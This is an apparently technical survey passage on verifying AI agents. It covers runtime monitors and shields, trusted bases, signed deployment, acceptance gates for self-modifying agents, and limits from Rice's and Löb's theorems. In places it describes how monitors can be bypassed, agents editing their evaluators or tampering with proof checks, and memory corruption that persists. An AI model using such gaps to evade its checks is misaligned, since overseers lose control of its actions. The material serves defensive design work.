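Here ○ means "from the next event on". If the event is an approval, the formula becomes true. If it is a payment, the formula becomes false. Any other event leaves it unchanged. The monitor needs a separate copy for each refund, because otherwise an approval for order 17 would also permit a payment for order 18:

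| Event | Verdict for order 17 | Verdict for order 18 |
|---|---|---|
| request 17 | not yet known | not yet known |
| approve 17 | satisfied | not yet known |
| request 18 | satisfied | not yet known |
| pay 17 | satisfied | not yet known |
| pay 18 | satisfied | violated |

To prevent the violation, the monitor must check each call before the tool runs, as Agent-C does, because by the time the last payment appears in a log, the money has already been sent.

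A tool can also compile the formula into a finite-state machine in advance. This rule needs only three states, one for each verdict, and the monitor makes one transition per event. According to *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025), the machine's size can grow doubly exponentially with the formula. Progression avoids building the machine, but the rewritten formulas can also grow exponentially, so tools simplify them after each event. Weak simplification can delay a verdict. For example, "the next event is an approval or it is not" is always true, but a simple tool may detect this only after the next event.

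### Promises without a deadline

Some formulas never get a final verdict. One example is □(request → ◇answer), which means "every request is eventually answered". After any finite history, staff might still answer every request, which would satisfy the formula, or leave later requests unanswered forever, which would violate it. Amjad and colleagues therefore conclude that no monitor will ever be useful for this property. For a single request, a monitor can confirm ◇answer when the answer arrives, but it can never refute it.

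Adding a deadline solves this, because it turns the promise into a safety property, like the fourteen-day rule for refund requests. Amjad and colleagues prove that a final verdict on any safety property remains possible after any history. Here that verdict can only be "violated", because a future request could always miss its deadline. The monitor also needs a clock, because an unanswered request produces no further events.

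Detecting a missed deadline is easier than preventing one. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) cites Fred Schneider's 2000 result that a monitor which can only stop an execution enforces exactly the safety properties. A monitor that can also suppress or insert actions enforces more. Schneider's result doesn't help with the fourteen-day rule, because the deadline still passes if the monitor stops the agent. The monitor has to insert an action before the deadline, such as passing the case to a manager on day twelve.

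If an agent's session has a definite end, the monitor can check for unfinished duties at that point. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that follow written company procedures. When an agent calls "done" to end its task while a required action is outstanding, MENTOR rejects the call and suggests one that would make progress. It stops after a set number of calls, so it cannot guarantee that the agent will finish.

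### Shields and backup controllers

A shield blocks an unsafe action or replaces it with a safe one. It has to look ahead, because an action can be harmless now but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the refund agent may email each customer only once and must tell the customer the outcome. If it uses that email to ask for a photograph, it can no longer report the outcome without breaking the limit, so a shield blocks the request.

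To find such actions, a tool treats the agent and its environment as opponents in a game. It first marks every state that breaks a rule. It then marks every state in which every available action could lead to a marked state, and repeats this step until it finds no more such states. The shield permits an action only if none of its possible outcomes is marked.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this approach for learned policies. The shield depends on the specification and a simplified model of the environment, but not on how the policy works inside. An engineer can therefore retrain the policy without changing the shield. If the environment changes, the shield may need a new model.

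MENTOR builds a similar game from a written manual and marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress. Anand and colleagues ran each test task five times. With the shield, the share of tasks in which GPT-5.4 mini succeeded all five times rose from 62% to 77% in a business-operations domain and from 21% to 40% in a retail domain. With other guards, agents often repeated blocked calls because they got no guidance on what to do instead.

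The Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed for control systems in the 1990s, switches controllers instead of correcting single actions. A complex controller normally runs the system. If that controller is about to put the system in a dangerous state, a small switching program hands control to a simple controller that engineers have verified. SEVerA's fallback works similarly for a single model output.

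Suppose a neural policy drives a warehouse robot at up to 2 metres per second, and the backup controller slows it by 1 metre per second every second. From top speed, the robot needs 2²/(2 × 1) = 2 metres to stop. If the switch checks the distance to the nearest obstacle every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.2 metres before the next check, so the switch must hand over to the backup controller once the obstacle is 2.2 metres away. If it hands over at 1 metre instead, the robot hits the obstacle at about 1.4 metres per second, even though the backup controller brakes exactly as verified.

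Shields and Simplex both depend on a safe continuation existing from every state they permit. In each of these states, a shield needs at least one action whose possible outcomes all lead to permitted states. Simplex needs a backup controller that can keep the system safe from any state in which it might take over. On a wet floor that halves the braking force, the robot needs 4 metres to stop, so a switching distance of 2.2 metres is no longer safe. The switch then needs an updated model of the environment.

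### When blocking does harm

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her to a later flight. The agent cancels her booking, which the rules allow. It then tries to book the later flight, which costs €150 more. Charges above €100 need a supervisor's approval, so the monitor blocks the booking. No supervisor is available, and someone else buys the last seat. The customer has lost her original seat even though the agent broke no rule.

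Blocking seemed safe because the rules contained only prohibitions, and doing nothing never breaks a prohibition. The rules should also have required that a customer who exchanges a flight ends up with a booking. With this rule and a model in which the supervisor may be absent, a shield would have blocked the cancellation until the agent had the approval.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by checking a whole plan before the first tool call. A language model writes the plan as a graph of steps and conditions. Dafny then checks that every call meets the tool's precondition, that the plan cannot get stuck, and that every path follows the rules, including rules that require a later action. While the agent works, a monitor checks each call. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can consult the plan for an alternative.

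Soteria's evaluation covered 207 tasks. On airline tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88% without a violation, compared with 56% for the best of four other methods. With plan verification but no monitor, agents using GPT-5.4-mini still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks, because an agent can depart from its plan and Dafny could not fully verify every plan.

Soteria had no violations in any test when the monitor was on. This is limited evidence, because the monitor enforces the same formulas that the researchers used to count violations, and they corrected some of these formulas while auditing the results. Enforcement also reduced task completion in some cases. Without a guard, Opus completed 30.2% of a set of long tasks with files and documents, but it completed only 11.6% without a violation. With Soteria, it completed 18.6%.

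### What the enforcement trusts

A guarantee from a monitor holds only if its trusted base is correct. For the refund agent, this includes:

| Part | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | It applies the rules correctly, and the agent cannot alter or disable it | The monitor crashes and the software lets every call through |
| Translation layer | It turns messages and tool results into the right events | It records "I'll think about it" as an approval |
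| Event sources | They report what happened and nothing else | The agent can write to the approval log |
| Coverage | Every way to pay a refund goes through the monitor | The agent has the payment service's password and can run its own programs |
| Version | The running software is the version that engineers checked | Someone edits a rule after the check |

MENTOR relies on a language model to translate the task and any free-text tool results into labels. A wrong label can lead to a wrong decision even when the game and the rules are correct. Anand and colleagues found that small commercial models labelled well enough, but open models struggled unless the researchers trained them to label.

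Ordinary code can introduce the same kind of error. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) gives an incident-response example in which application functions outside the monitor determine whether an approval is valid and what kind of content a report contains. If the approval function accepts an expired approval, the monitor correctly applies its rule to an event that wrongly records the approval as valid.

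*VIGIL* (2026), a monitor for add-on skills that extend what an agent can do, trusts neither the agent nor the text that steers it, so it needs a record of events that the agent cannot forge. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* likewise holds that any rule that depends on past events requires reliable information about where those events came from.

The easiest way to ensure that the monitor checks every payment is to give it alone the password for the payment service, so that the agent has no other way to pay. Engineers also have to decide what happens if the monitor fails. The usual choice is to refuse every call, but this is safe only if stopping is safe. Refusing calls would delay a refund, but a robot that has to keep steering needs a backup controller.

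Soteria also relies on descriptions of what each tool does. Its monitor compares each tool's result with the description and stops the run if they disagree. This check could reveal the added shipping cost if the payment service reports the amount it paid and the description limits that amount, but only after the first customer has received the money.

### From the checked version to the running one

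If engineers verify a revision on Monday and install it on Friday, the installed software may differ from the version they verified. Someone may have edited a file, a build tool may have fetched a newer library, or an administrator may have installed the wrong version. Their proof would still be correct, but it would not apply to the installed software.

A cryptographic hash detects such changes. It is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. The verification tool records the hash of the files it checked, and the system recomputes it before loading them. The hash should cover everything the proof relied on, which for the refund agent includes the program, prompts, permission policy, tool descriptions and any model weights.

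An attacker who can replace both the files and the recorded hash would still pass this test. To prevent this, the verifier signs the hash with a private key, and the running system checks the signature with the matching public key. The attacker cannot produce a valid signature without the private key. But an old version with a known fault still has a valid signature, so the system should also reject any version numbered below the current one. *Distributed Just Ahead Of Time Verification of Cyber Physical Critical Infrastructures* describes a related safeguard called secure boot, which lets a device load only known, trusted software.

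The parts of a revision must also take effect together. Suppose a maintainer moves the €100 limit from the agent's program into its permission policy. Each complete version enforces the limit, but if the new program starts a minute before the new policy, neither the program nor the policy enforces it during that minute. Atomic activation avoids this gap by installing the complete new version alongside the old one, checking its signature, and then changing a single pointer that determines which version handles the next case. Cases already under way still need one of the treatments described for running workflows.

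Signatures show only that the files are the ones the verifier approved, not that the specification was right or that the software stays unchanged in memory after loading.

### Checking controller code before upload

*A Trusted Safety Verifier for Process Controller Code* (McLaughlin, Zonouz and colleagues, 2014) presents the Trusted Safety Verifier (TSV), a small computer placed between a factory's network and a programmable logic controller. The TSV intercepts all new controller code and passes it on only if the code meets the plant's safety rules. Because the same device checks and uploads the code, nobody on the network can swap the code between the two steps.

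TSV translates the controller's machine-level code into a simpler language. It then groups together all inputs that lead to the same symbolic result, which avoids checking every possible number separately. From these groups it builds a graph of what the program can do over many cycles, and a model checker compares the graph with rules in temporal logic. For a traffic light, one rule is:

□¬(green₁ ∧ green₂)

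The researchers added code that turned on both green lights after one normal round. TSV rejected the program, reported the timer change that led to the violation, and helped locate the responsible instruction.

The prototype ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. Checks on six example programs took less than three minutes on average and less than six at most. If the graph becomes too large, TSV explores only a limited number of cycles and can miss a fault that first appears after the limit. Exploring 14 cycles of the traffic-light program took about 17 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and two on a desktop computer. McLaughlin and colleagues suggest rejecting programs that produce a longer chain of new outputs than the tool can explore, but this could also reject legitimate programs.

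TSV reduces the trusted base from the whole control network to the controller and one small computer. That computer still runs about 17,900 lines of the researchers' own C++, as well as Linux, an SMT solver and a model checker. Someone has to install new safety rules in person at the plant, because an attacker who could change them remotely could make unsafe code pass.

The device does not protect against false sensor readings, controller firmware that an attacker has altered, or an insider with physical access. A monitor between the controller and the machinery could catch some unsafe commands from an altered controller, so it complements checking before upload.

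### Corruption that persists

If an agent cannot change itself, restarting it usually removes the effect of a malicious message. An agent that learns from its work may retain that effect in its memory, a new tool or its model weights. Lin, Deng and colleagues warn in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) that such corruption can outlast the session and shape later revisions, even if the attacker never returns. It can also spread to other agents that share memory or tools.

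Lin and colleagues divide these agents into five parts and their revision cycle into five stages. They judge that 17 of the 25 combinations face critical threats with no effective defence, though this is based on expert assessment rather than measurement. They also tested two open-source frameworks with 40 harmful inputs. One framework could save new skills through a route that its security scanner did not cover, and all 40 inputs made lasting changes through that route. On the route that the scanner did cover, it blocked only one input. The other framework held all 40 changes for a person to approve. Lin and colleagues count these as blocked, although they did not test how many a busy user would approve.

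They recommend keeping safety checks where the agent cannot modify them and covering every route by which a change can become permanent. They also recommend tracking safety across versions, because small losses can add up over many revisions even when no single change looks alarming.

Hashes and signatures can show that nobody has altered a memory since the agent saved it, but not that the memory was true. If it turns out to be false, engineers also have to find the tools and later memories that the agent derived from it. An audit trail that records the source of each change makes this possible. Without one, they may have to restore an older version and lose everything the agent has learned since.

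## How should an agent's changes to itself be accepted or rejected?

An agent that revises itself needs an acceptance gate, a procedure for deciding whether a proposed revision takes effect. The gate can require a proof, a higher score on a benchmark (a set of test tasks), or a statistical test that limits the chance of a wrong decision. Many gates check only whether the new version performs better, not whether it still meets its specification.

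### Proof or measured performance

Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design from 2003, sets the strictest standard. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the machine changes its own program only when it has a formal proof that the change is more useful than carrying on as before, including continuing to search for a better change. If the axioms describe the machine and its surroundings correctly, every accepted change is worth making. The axioms may include probabilities, so the design can handle uncertainty. Writing the axioms and finding the proofs is difficult. To prove that a reworded prompt improves the refund agent, the machine would need a mathematical model of how the language model responds to the new wording and how customers respond to the agent, and nobody has such a model.

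The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with measurement. It rewrites its own code, runs each new version on coding tasks, and keeps an archive of versions from which it builds later ones. This works for changes that nobody can analyse, but a good score guarantees very little, because the new version may have scored well by chance or may now fail tasks that the old one solved.

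A statistical test also relies on measurement, but it demands enough evidence to make luck an unlikely explanation.

| Gate | Evidence required | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | A derivation showing that the change is worth making | The change is beneficial if the axioms are true |
| Benchmark | A good score on the test tasks | This version achieved this score on these tasks |
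| Statistical test with an error budget | Strong evidence of a higher average score | The chance of ever accepting a change that is no improvement stays below a chosen limit, if the test tasks represent the real ones |

### Why small error rates add up

Suppose an agent proposes 100 changes, none of which helps, and the gate has a 1% chance of wrongly accepting each one. If the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is about 63%, by the same arithmetic as in Dijkstra's example of a hundred components. The chance can be higher if the decisions are not independent, and it is lower if some of the changes are real improvements, because accepting those is not a mistake.

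Wu and colleagues measured the problem in a simple program that calculates integrals and can change how finely it divides each one. A weak gate compared the old and new settings on eight randomly drawn tasks and accepted any apparent improvement. Each run had 40 rounds of proposals. In 76.5% of 2,000 runs at one of two accuracy levels, the gate accepted at least one change that was not an improvement.

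Their remedy is to give the whole run an error budget and each test a share of it. One possible share for test number k is:

budget / (k(k + 1))

These shares never add up to more than the budget, however many tests there are. With a budget of 5%, the first test is allowed a 2.5% chance of error, the second 0.83% and the hundredth 0.0005%. The chance of at least one error is no more than the sum of the individual chances, so the limit holds even if the tests depend on one another. The gate has to reserve each share before it reads the results, and a restart must not reset the test count.

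A test with a smaller share of the error budget requires more evidence to accept a change. Suppose a new version solves five percentage points more tasks than the old one. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, running both versions on about 8,100 tasks is enough for an 80% chance of accepting the new one on the first test, but the hundredth test takes about 18,200. Other kinds of test may need fewer tasks, but a benchmark of a few dozen can confirm only large improvements. Staying within the error budget also doesn't ensure progress, since a gate that rejects every change never exceeds it.

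### Testing while the results come in

With an ordinary statistical test, an engineer fixes the number of tasks in advance. If the engineer instead checks the result after every task and stops as soon as it seems good, the chance of a false positive rises. An anytime-valid test allows the engineer to stop at any point.

One such test works like a series of bets that the new version is better. The stake starts at 1. Both versions attempt each task, and X is 1 if only the new one succeeds, −1 if only the old one does, and 0 otherwise. After each task, the test multiplies the stake by 1 + λX, where λ is the fraction of the stake it bets. With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it.

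If the new version is no better, the stake does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. A test with a 5% error limit therefore accepts the change when the stake reaches 20, for example after eight wins and no losses, or eleven wins and two losses. The hundredth test in the budget above would need a stake of 202,000, which takes at least 31 wins at this value of λ.

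*PACE* (2026) uses an anytime-valid test but applies the same error limit to every decision. It rejects a correction across rounds because one version of that correction was so cautious that it sometimes missed the real improvement. As a result, PACE does not limit the chance of an error over the whole run, so testing 100 useless changes at 1% each could still produce a 63% risk of accepting at least one.

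### SEA, a self-evolving coding agent

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) combines such tests in a system called SEA. SEA keeps the base language model frozen. It may change a steering layer, which determines how often the agent receives each of several short strategy instructions, such as to explore broadly or edit early. It may also change the harness, meaning the prompts, tools, step limits and memory around the model. Control programs outside the agent accept or reject each change and record the decision and the error budget it used.

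Sengupta tested SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent must fix real software bugs. The control had the same scaffolding with all of SEA's algorithms switched off. With the model GPT-5.5, SEA solved 34 tasks and the control solved 29. With GLM 5.2, SEA solved 28 and the control solved 24.

These gains of five and four tasks provide little evidence about the acceptance gate. The full runs did not use the gate for harness edits, because one round with it took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other scheduled algorithms together. In a separate run with only that gate, the gate accepted no edits, so the agent ran in the control configuration throughout. The agent solved 36 tasks, seven more than the control. Two runs of the same configuration therefore differed by more than either gain, and every reported result comes from a single run.

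A gain of five tasks would not pass the first test in the 5% budget either, because that test requires a p-value of at most 2.5%. Even if the new version solved five tasks that the old one failed and lost none, the exact test that Wu and colleagues use for such pairs would give a p-value of (1/2)⁵, or 3.1%.

SEA's gate for harness edits is also more lenient in that it accepts an edit if the lower limit on its estimated gain is no worse than a small negative tolerance. A series of accepted edits could therefore slowly make the agent worse. Sengupta leaves open whether the statistical guarantees still hold when an agent's own changes alter the data used to judge it.

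### Gains on failed tasks, losses on others

An agent that learns from its failures may fix them and break something else. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* gives a rule for weighing the two. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent currently fails, G the part of the overall gain that comes from those tasks, and D the average size of the change on tasks it currently handles well. Then:

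overall gain ≥ G − (1 − Z)D

Suppose the refund agent fails 30% of its cases. If a revision has G = 0.10 and D at most 0.10, the overall gain is at least 0.10 − 0.7 × 0.10 = 0.03. The rule estimates these quantities on validation tasks, subtracts a margin for measurement error, and accepts the revision only if the result is positive. Over many revisions, the guaranteed gains add up, and the total chance of error is limited.

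The proof assumes that the language model stays fixed, that the reward lies between 0 and 1 and keeps the same definition, and that the mix of user tasks does not depend on the agent. The last assumption fails if customers discover that the new version accepts a particular excuse and start using it. The theory can correct for such effects, but only if the shop knows a limit on their size before deployment. The guarantee also applies only to averages, so it does not protect small groups of customers, and the average guarantees for retrained networks have the same limitation.

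The rule stops working as the agent improves. An agent that fails 5% of its tasks can gain at most 0.05 from fixing them. With the same limit on D, the rule requires a gain of more than 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095, so it rejects even a revision that fixes every failure and breaks nothing. A second rule uses the measured losses instead of the largest permitted ones, so it can still accept revisions to agents with higher success rates. But as the agent approaches a perfect score, the remaining gains shrink and take more test runs to confirm.

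In an experiment with data-science programming problems, a language model generated 288 revisions. About a third appeared to meet the target in the researchers' tests on separate tasks, but only two passed validation. Further runs confirmed that one rejected revision raised success on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points, although the 48 validation tasks had not provided enough evidence to accept it.

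### The case against classifiers

A trained classifier is a faster gate. It looks at features of a proposed change and predicts whether the change is safe. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that such a gate cannot allow endless improvement and also keep the total risk limited. Let f be the share of unsafe changes the gate accepts at a given step, and t the share of safe changes it accepts. The argument runs as follows:

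1. Safe and unsafe changes overlap. Any set of feature values that safe changes produce with positive probability can also come from unsafe ones.
2. It follows that t ≤ C · f^β, where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than 1.
3. Limited risk means that the values of f over all steps have a finite sum. Endless improvement means that the values of t have an infinite sum.
4. If f falls like 1/nᵖ at step n, with p greater than 1, the bound forces the sum of t to be finite as well. The gate then accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average.

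The bound in step 2 is a standard inequality. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, it becomes t ≤ 2.72 · f^(2/3), where t is the fraction of safe changes the gate accepts and f is the fraction of unsafe changes it accepts. A gate that accepts one in a million unsafe changes can then accept at most 0.027% of safe ones.

Scrivens acknowledges that the conclusion does not hold if f falls more slowly, for example like 1/(n ln² n), because a classifier can then satisfy both conditions. But under any schedule, a classifier can accept only a limited number of safe changes in a fixed number of steps. With the same two bell curves, a million steps and a total f of 1, the best possible classifier would accept about 87 changes if every proposal were safe.

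Scrivens's alternative is a verifier that starts from parameters already known to be safe. Suppose a robot's path stays at least a distance m from every obstacle, and a change of size s in the parameters moves the path by at most L × s. Any change smaller than m/L is then safe, and the verifier accepts exactly those changes. The parameters within this limit form a region proved acceptable in advance, like a locally invariant domain. According to Scrivens, the verifier accepts about 500,000 changes over a million steps, compared with the classifier's 87.

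### Does the comparison hold up?

The figure of 500,000 assumes that the verifier accepts half of all proposals. Any verifier of this kind can reach that rate if the proposed changes are small enough.

Scrivens (2026), in *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, tested classifiers and a verifier on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. The classifiers did badly. One accepted 42% of safe changes and 37% of unsafe ones, and another rejected everything after step 42. But they were tested on random changes about 21 times as large as the verifier's radius. Scrivens calculates that the verifier would accept fewer than one in a million changes of that size. The verifier was instead tested on 500 changes that were about 30 times smaller than the classifiers' and accepted them all. All 500 were safe, so a gate that accepted everything would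 have had the same result.

The overlap assumption also makes the theorem narrower than the contrast between classifiers and verifiers suggests. The assumption is false for any gate that can measure the distance from the starting parameters, because the verifier's region contains safe changes and no unsafe ones. A classifier with that measurement could apply the same rule. The theorem therefore applies to gates with too little information, whatever their type. Running more tests on each candidate gives a statistical gate more information, so it can keep accepting real improvements while its error limit shrinks.

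Scrivens also tried the verifier on GPT-2, an older language model with 124 million parameters, by training 147,456 parameters added to the model. A version counted as safe if its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, stayed below twice its value after training, so the test measured language ability rather than safety in the usual sense. All 50 random changes tested inside the region met this condition, and the verifier accepted an estimated 35.2% of safe changes.

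That experiment does not prove the region safe. Scrivens estimated L from random samples and multiplied the estimate by five, which does not guarantee an upper limit on L. If 5.8% of the changes in the region were unsafe, a sample of 50 would include none of them about 5% of the time. The reported radius of 2.53 is a cap set at half the length of the parameter vector, whereas m/L would be about 97.

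Scrivens also derives a formula for L that needs no sampling. For a model of GPT-2's size, the formula gives a region large enough for only about 3.5 training steps, and for one with seven billion parameters, about 2.3, so most useful training would leave the region almost at once.

A system can go further by verifying the new parameters and drawing another region around them, but it must repeat the demanding check each time. On a simulated robot arm with obstacles, the radius shrank from 0.084 to 0.005 over ten regions in one run, and improvement almost stopped. One of five runs accepted six unsafe changes. Scrivens also fine-tuned Qwen2.5, a 7.6-billion-parameter model, using 50 harmful prompts as the safety check. The check rejected 20 of the 49 versions it examined, but the final model still failed it, which could not happen with a sound gate and a safe starting model.

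### Keeping the checker out of the agent's reach

Like a monitor, a gate gives no guarantee if the agent can edit it. The error budget of Wu and colleagues assumes that the agent cannot change the evaluator, control the test data or alter the record of how much of the budget it has used. Any change to these parts needs a separate justification. A proof system cannot in general justify changes to itself, because Löb's theorem limits what it can prove about its own reliability. SEA similarly separates the tests that the agent writes from the bug report to guide its work from the hidden tests, which are used only to measure the final result.

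Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution*, apply this separation to agents that write mathematical proofs. An agent may rewrite its workflow, prompts and tools, as well as the instructions for making further revisions. A fixed program outside its workspace runs the proof checker Lean, calculates scores and manages the test problems. It ignores the agent's own reports of success and applies several protections:

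- It attaches each submitted proof to the original theorem and checks it again in Lean.
- It rejects commands that could replace the theorem with a different one.
- It rejects "sorry" and "admit", placeholders that stand in for missing parts of a proof.
- It runs the agent's code in a separate process on a copy of the workspace, and reverts or rejects any tampering it detects with the fixed files.

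Over 15 generations, the best agent's solve rate on 244 held-out problems rose from 12.7% to 45.1%. During the run, the fixed program replaced problems that every agent in a generation had solved, often with harder ones. In a comparison run where the problems stayed the same, the best agent reached 32.0%. Each figure comes from a single run.

Progress was uneven, and one agent from the ninth generation solved only 11.9%, fewer than the original. Li and colleagues use Lean to guarantee that each accepted proof is correct, and benchmark scores to determine which versions of the agent to build on. As in SEVerA, the guarantee for each answer holds however the agent revises itself.

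The refund shop could use the same design by keeping its payment limits, approval log and test cases outside the agent's workspace. A revision that made the agent more gullible might not break any payment rules, so the test cases would have to catch it.

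## What cannot be verified, in principle or at realistic size?

No program can correctly decide, for every possible agent, whether that agent obeys its rules, although a fixed program can check any proof that an agent submits. This limit follows from Rice's theorem (1953), from which people often draw stronger conclusions than it supports. In practice, most verification tools run out of time or memory before they reach this limit.

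### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) proved, in modern terms, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether what it computes has a given non-trivial property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to decide.

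No verifier can determine, for every agent, whether it obeys the rule that large refunds need approval. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. For any program Q, one can build a refund agent that handles requests properly and also runs one step of Q every second. If Q ever stops, the agent pays €800 without approval. The agent breaks the rule exactly when Q stops, so a verifier that worked for every agent would solve the halting problem.

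For other properties, the agent can run Q first and, if Q stops, answer requests as some chosen program would. If Q never stops, the agent never answers. If an agent that never answers has the property, the chosen program must lack it, and vice versa.

Any verifier for arbitrary programs must therefore sometimes give a wrong answer, run forever or answer "unknown". The theorem rules out a single algorithm that works for all agents, but it may still be possible to prove a particular agent safe. If the refund agent can reach the payment service only through code that checks for approval, a short proof can show that the agent is safe, even if it also runs Q.

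Finite-state models are decidable. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that a computer with M bits of memory has 2ᴹ states, so a search could in principle settle any question about it. But one kilobyte already gives about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, too many to check one by one. They recommend building systems from parts with proven properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

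A sound verifier can also reject any program it fails to prove correct. Dafny works this way, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite correct programs until the proof succeeds.

### Gates that must always decide

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to show that no acceptance gate can always reach a decision and accept exactly the revisions that are improvements. Suppose the current agent fails a certain task, and a proposed revision contains the gate's code and runs it on itself. The revision then fails the task if the gate accepts it and succeeds if the gate rejects it, so the gate is wrong in both cases. Scrivens's theorem applied to gates with too little information, but this one applies even to a gate that can read all the code.

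A randomized gate that errs at most a third of the time can't exist either, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of coin flips and take the majority verdict. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome revision harder to find but doesn't eliminate it. The theorem does not cover a gate that consults a person.

A gate can easily rule out false improvements by requiring a proof from a sound proof system, but Moser and colleagues show that such a gate also rejects infinitely many real ones.

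A time limit makes the problem decidable. If "improvement" means a higher score within T steps, the gate can run each candidate for T steps and compare. The revision that runs the gate inside itself then fails, because the gate takes longer than T steps. But this guarantees improvement only in the timed score. Suppose an agent solves all ten of its tasks, each too slowly for the limit, so its measured score is 0. Each revision makes one task fast and makes the agent unable to solve another. After five revisions, all accepted by the gate, the measured score is 5, but the agent solves only five tasks instead of ten. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a larger limit.

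### Trusting a successor

An agent that uses proofs to approve its own successors faces a further obstacle, Löb's theorem. Let T be a consistent proof system that includes ordinary arithmetic. One might expect T to prove, for any statement A, "if T proves A, then A is true". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* explains for Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, this is possible only in the trivial case where the system already proves A. The argument is short:

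1. Suppose T proves "if T proves A, then A". Construct a sentence S that means "if T proves S, then A".
2. Reason within T. If T proves S, then T also proves that it proves S, because checking a proof is mechanical. Combining the two, T proves A.
3. By the assumption in step 1, A follows. T has now shown that if T proves S, then A, which is S itself.
4. So T proves S. It can also prove that it does so, and A follows.

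In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described what this means for self-modifying agents. Suppose an agent acts only when T proves the action safe, and it wants to build a more capable successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot predict all the successor's future actions, so it cannot check them one by one. It has to argue in general that the successor will take only actions that T proves safe, and that those actions are therefore safe. The last step needs "if T proves an action safe, it is safe" for actions that T has not yet proved safe, and by Löb's theorem T cannot prove this. The agent could approve a successor with a weaker proof system, whose reliability T can prove, but each generation would be able to prove less than the one before.

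*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a simpler case. A machine builds an assistant that looks for proofs in the machine's own system. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine cannot conclude that A is true. It has to obtain the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the outcome.

Weaver responds by letting the machine act on something weaker than truth. He calls a statement "assertible" if a perfect justification for it exists. His system proves that all its own theorems are assertible, but it has no general rule that assertible statements are true. If the underlying arithmetic axioms are true, the system never proves a false arithmetical statement assertible. The designers still have to decide, outside the system, that assertibility is a good enough reason to act. *Löb-Safe Logics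 for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead proposes two logics of knowledge and belief in which the obstacle does not arise.

Other replies replace proof with probability or approximation. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, build on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain expected-utility maximisers never strictly prefer to modify themselves. One proof assumes that the agent's separate decisions are already well coordinated, an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable". Even a stable agent may be unsafe, since an agent with harmful goals may be content to keep them. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited number of steps. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) suggests that a system which revises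 estimates in response to arguments might be able to trust itself, but leaves open how such a system would work.

The gates described earlier avoid part of the problem because they check each successor's program against a fixed external specification. The refund shop's checker requires a proof that each version of the code never pays a large refund without approval, but it doesn't require a proof that the new agent reasons soundly. However, people still have to accept the checker's proof system on grounds from outside that system, and the obstacle returns if an agent proposes to replace the checker.

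### Is general AI unverifiable?

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) claims that no algorithm can certify that a truly general AI is safe, either as it stands or as it modifies itself.

The first part relies on Rice's theorem and on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which shows that no algorithm can list every logical statement that holds in all finite structures. Gumbau Mezquita uses the second theorem to argue that restricting AI to finite hardware does not help. His conclusion depends on the premise that one method must handle arbitrary programs, or arbitrary statements about finite systems of every size. He accepts that any single, fixed finite system is decidable, although the search may be impractically long. Some properties of an agent can be proved even if the agent can run any program, as the refund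 agent that runs Q shows.

For the second part, he models self-modification as an update rule that turns any program into its next version. He proves that for certain rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it keeps its status, safe or unsafe, after the update. If the result of an update depends only on what the old program computes, then whether a program keeps its status is a property of its behaviour, and Rice's theorem applies. His theorem also starts from arbitrary programs, and it requires an update rule that turns at least one safe program unsafe.

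One proof can cover every version of a system that keeps changing if the designer restricts the updates. For example, the refund limit can change every day between €0 and €100, and one proof covers every version. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that algorithms can certify lasting safety only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing, but this does not follow, and his own example is a counterexample. The property in that example is that a program answers every input, and the update makes it answer at most input 0. If we know that the current version has the property, we also know that the next version will lack it. It is undecidable whether the current version has it. Under some other update rules, the next version's status is undecidable even when the current version is known to be safe, but a designer can prohibit such rules. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that his theorem may not apply to restricted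 updates, and points out that the restriction sacrifices some capacity for self-improvement.

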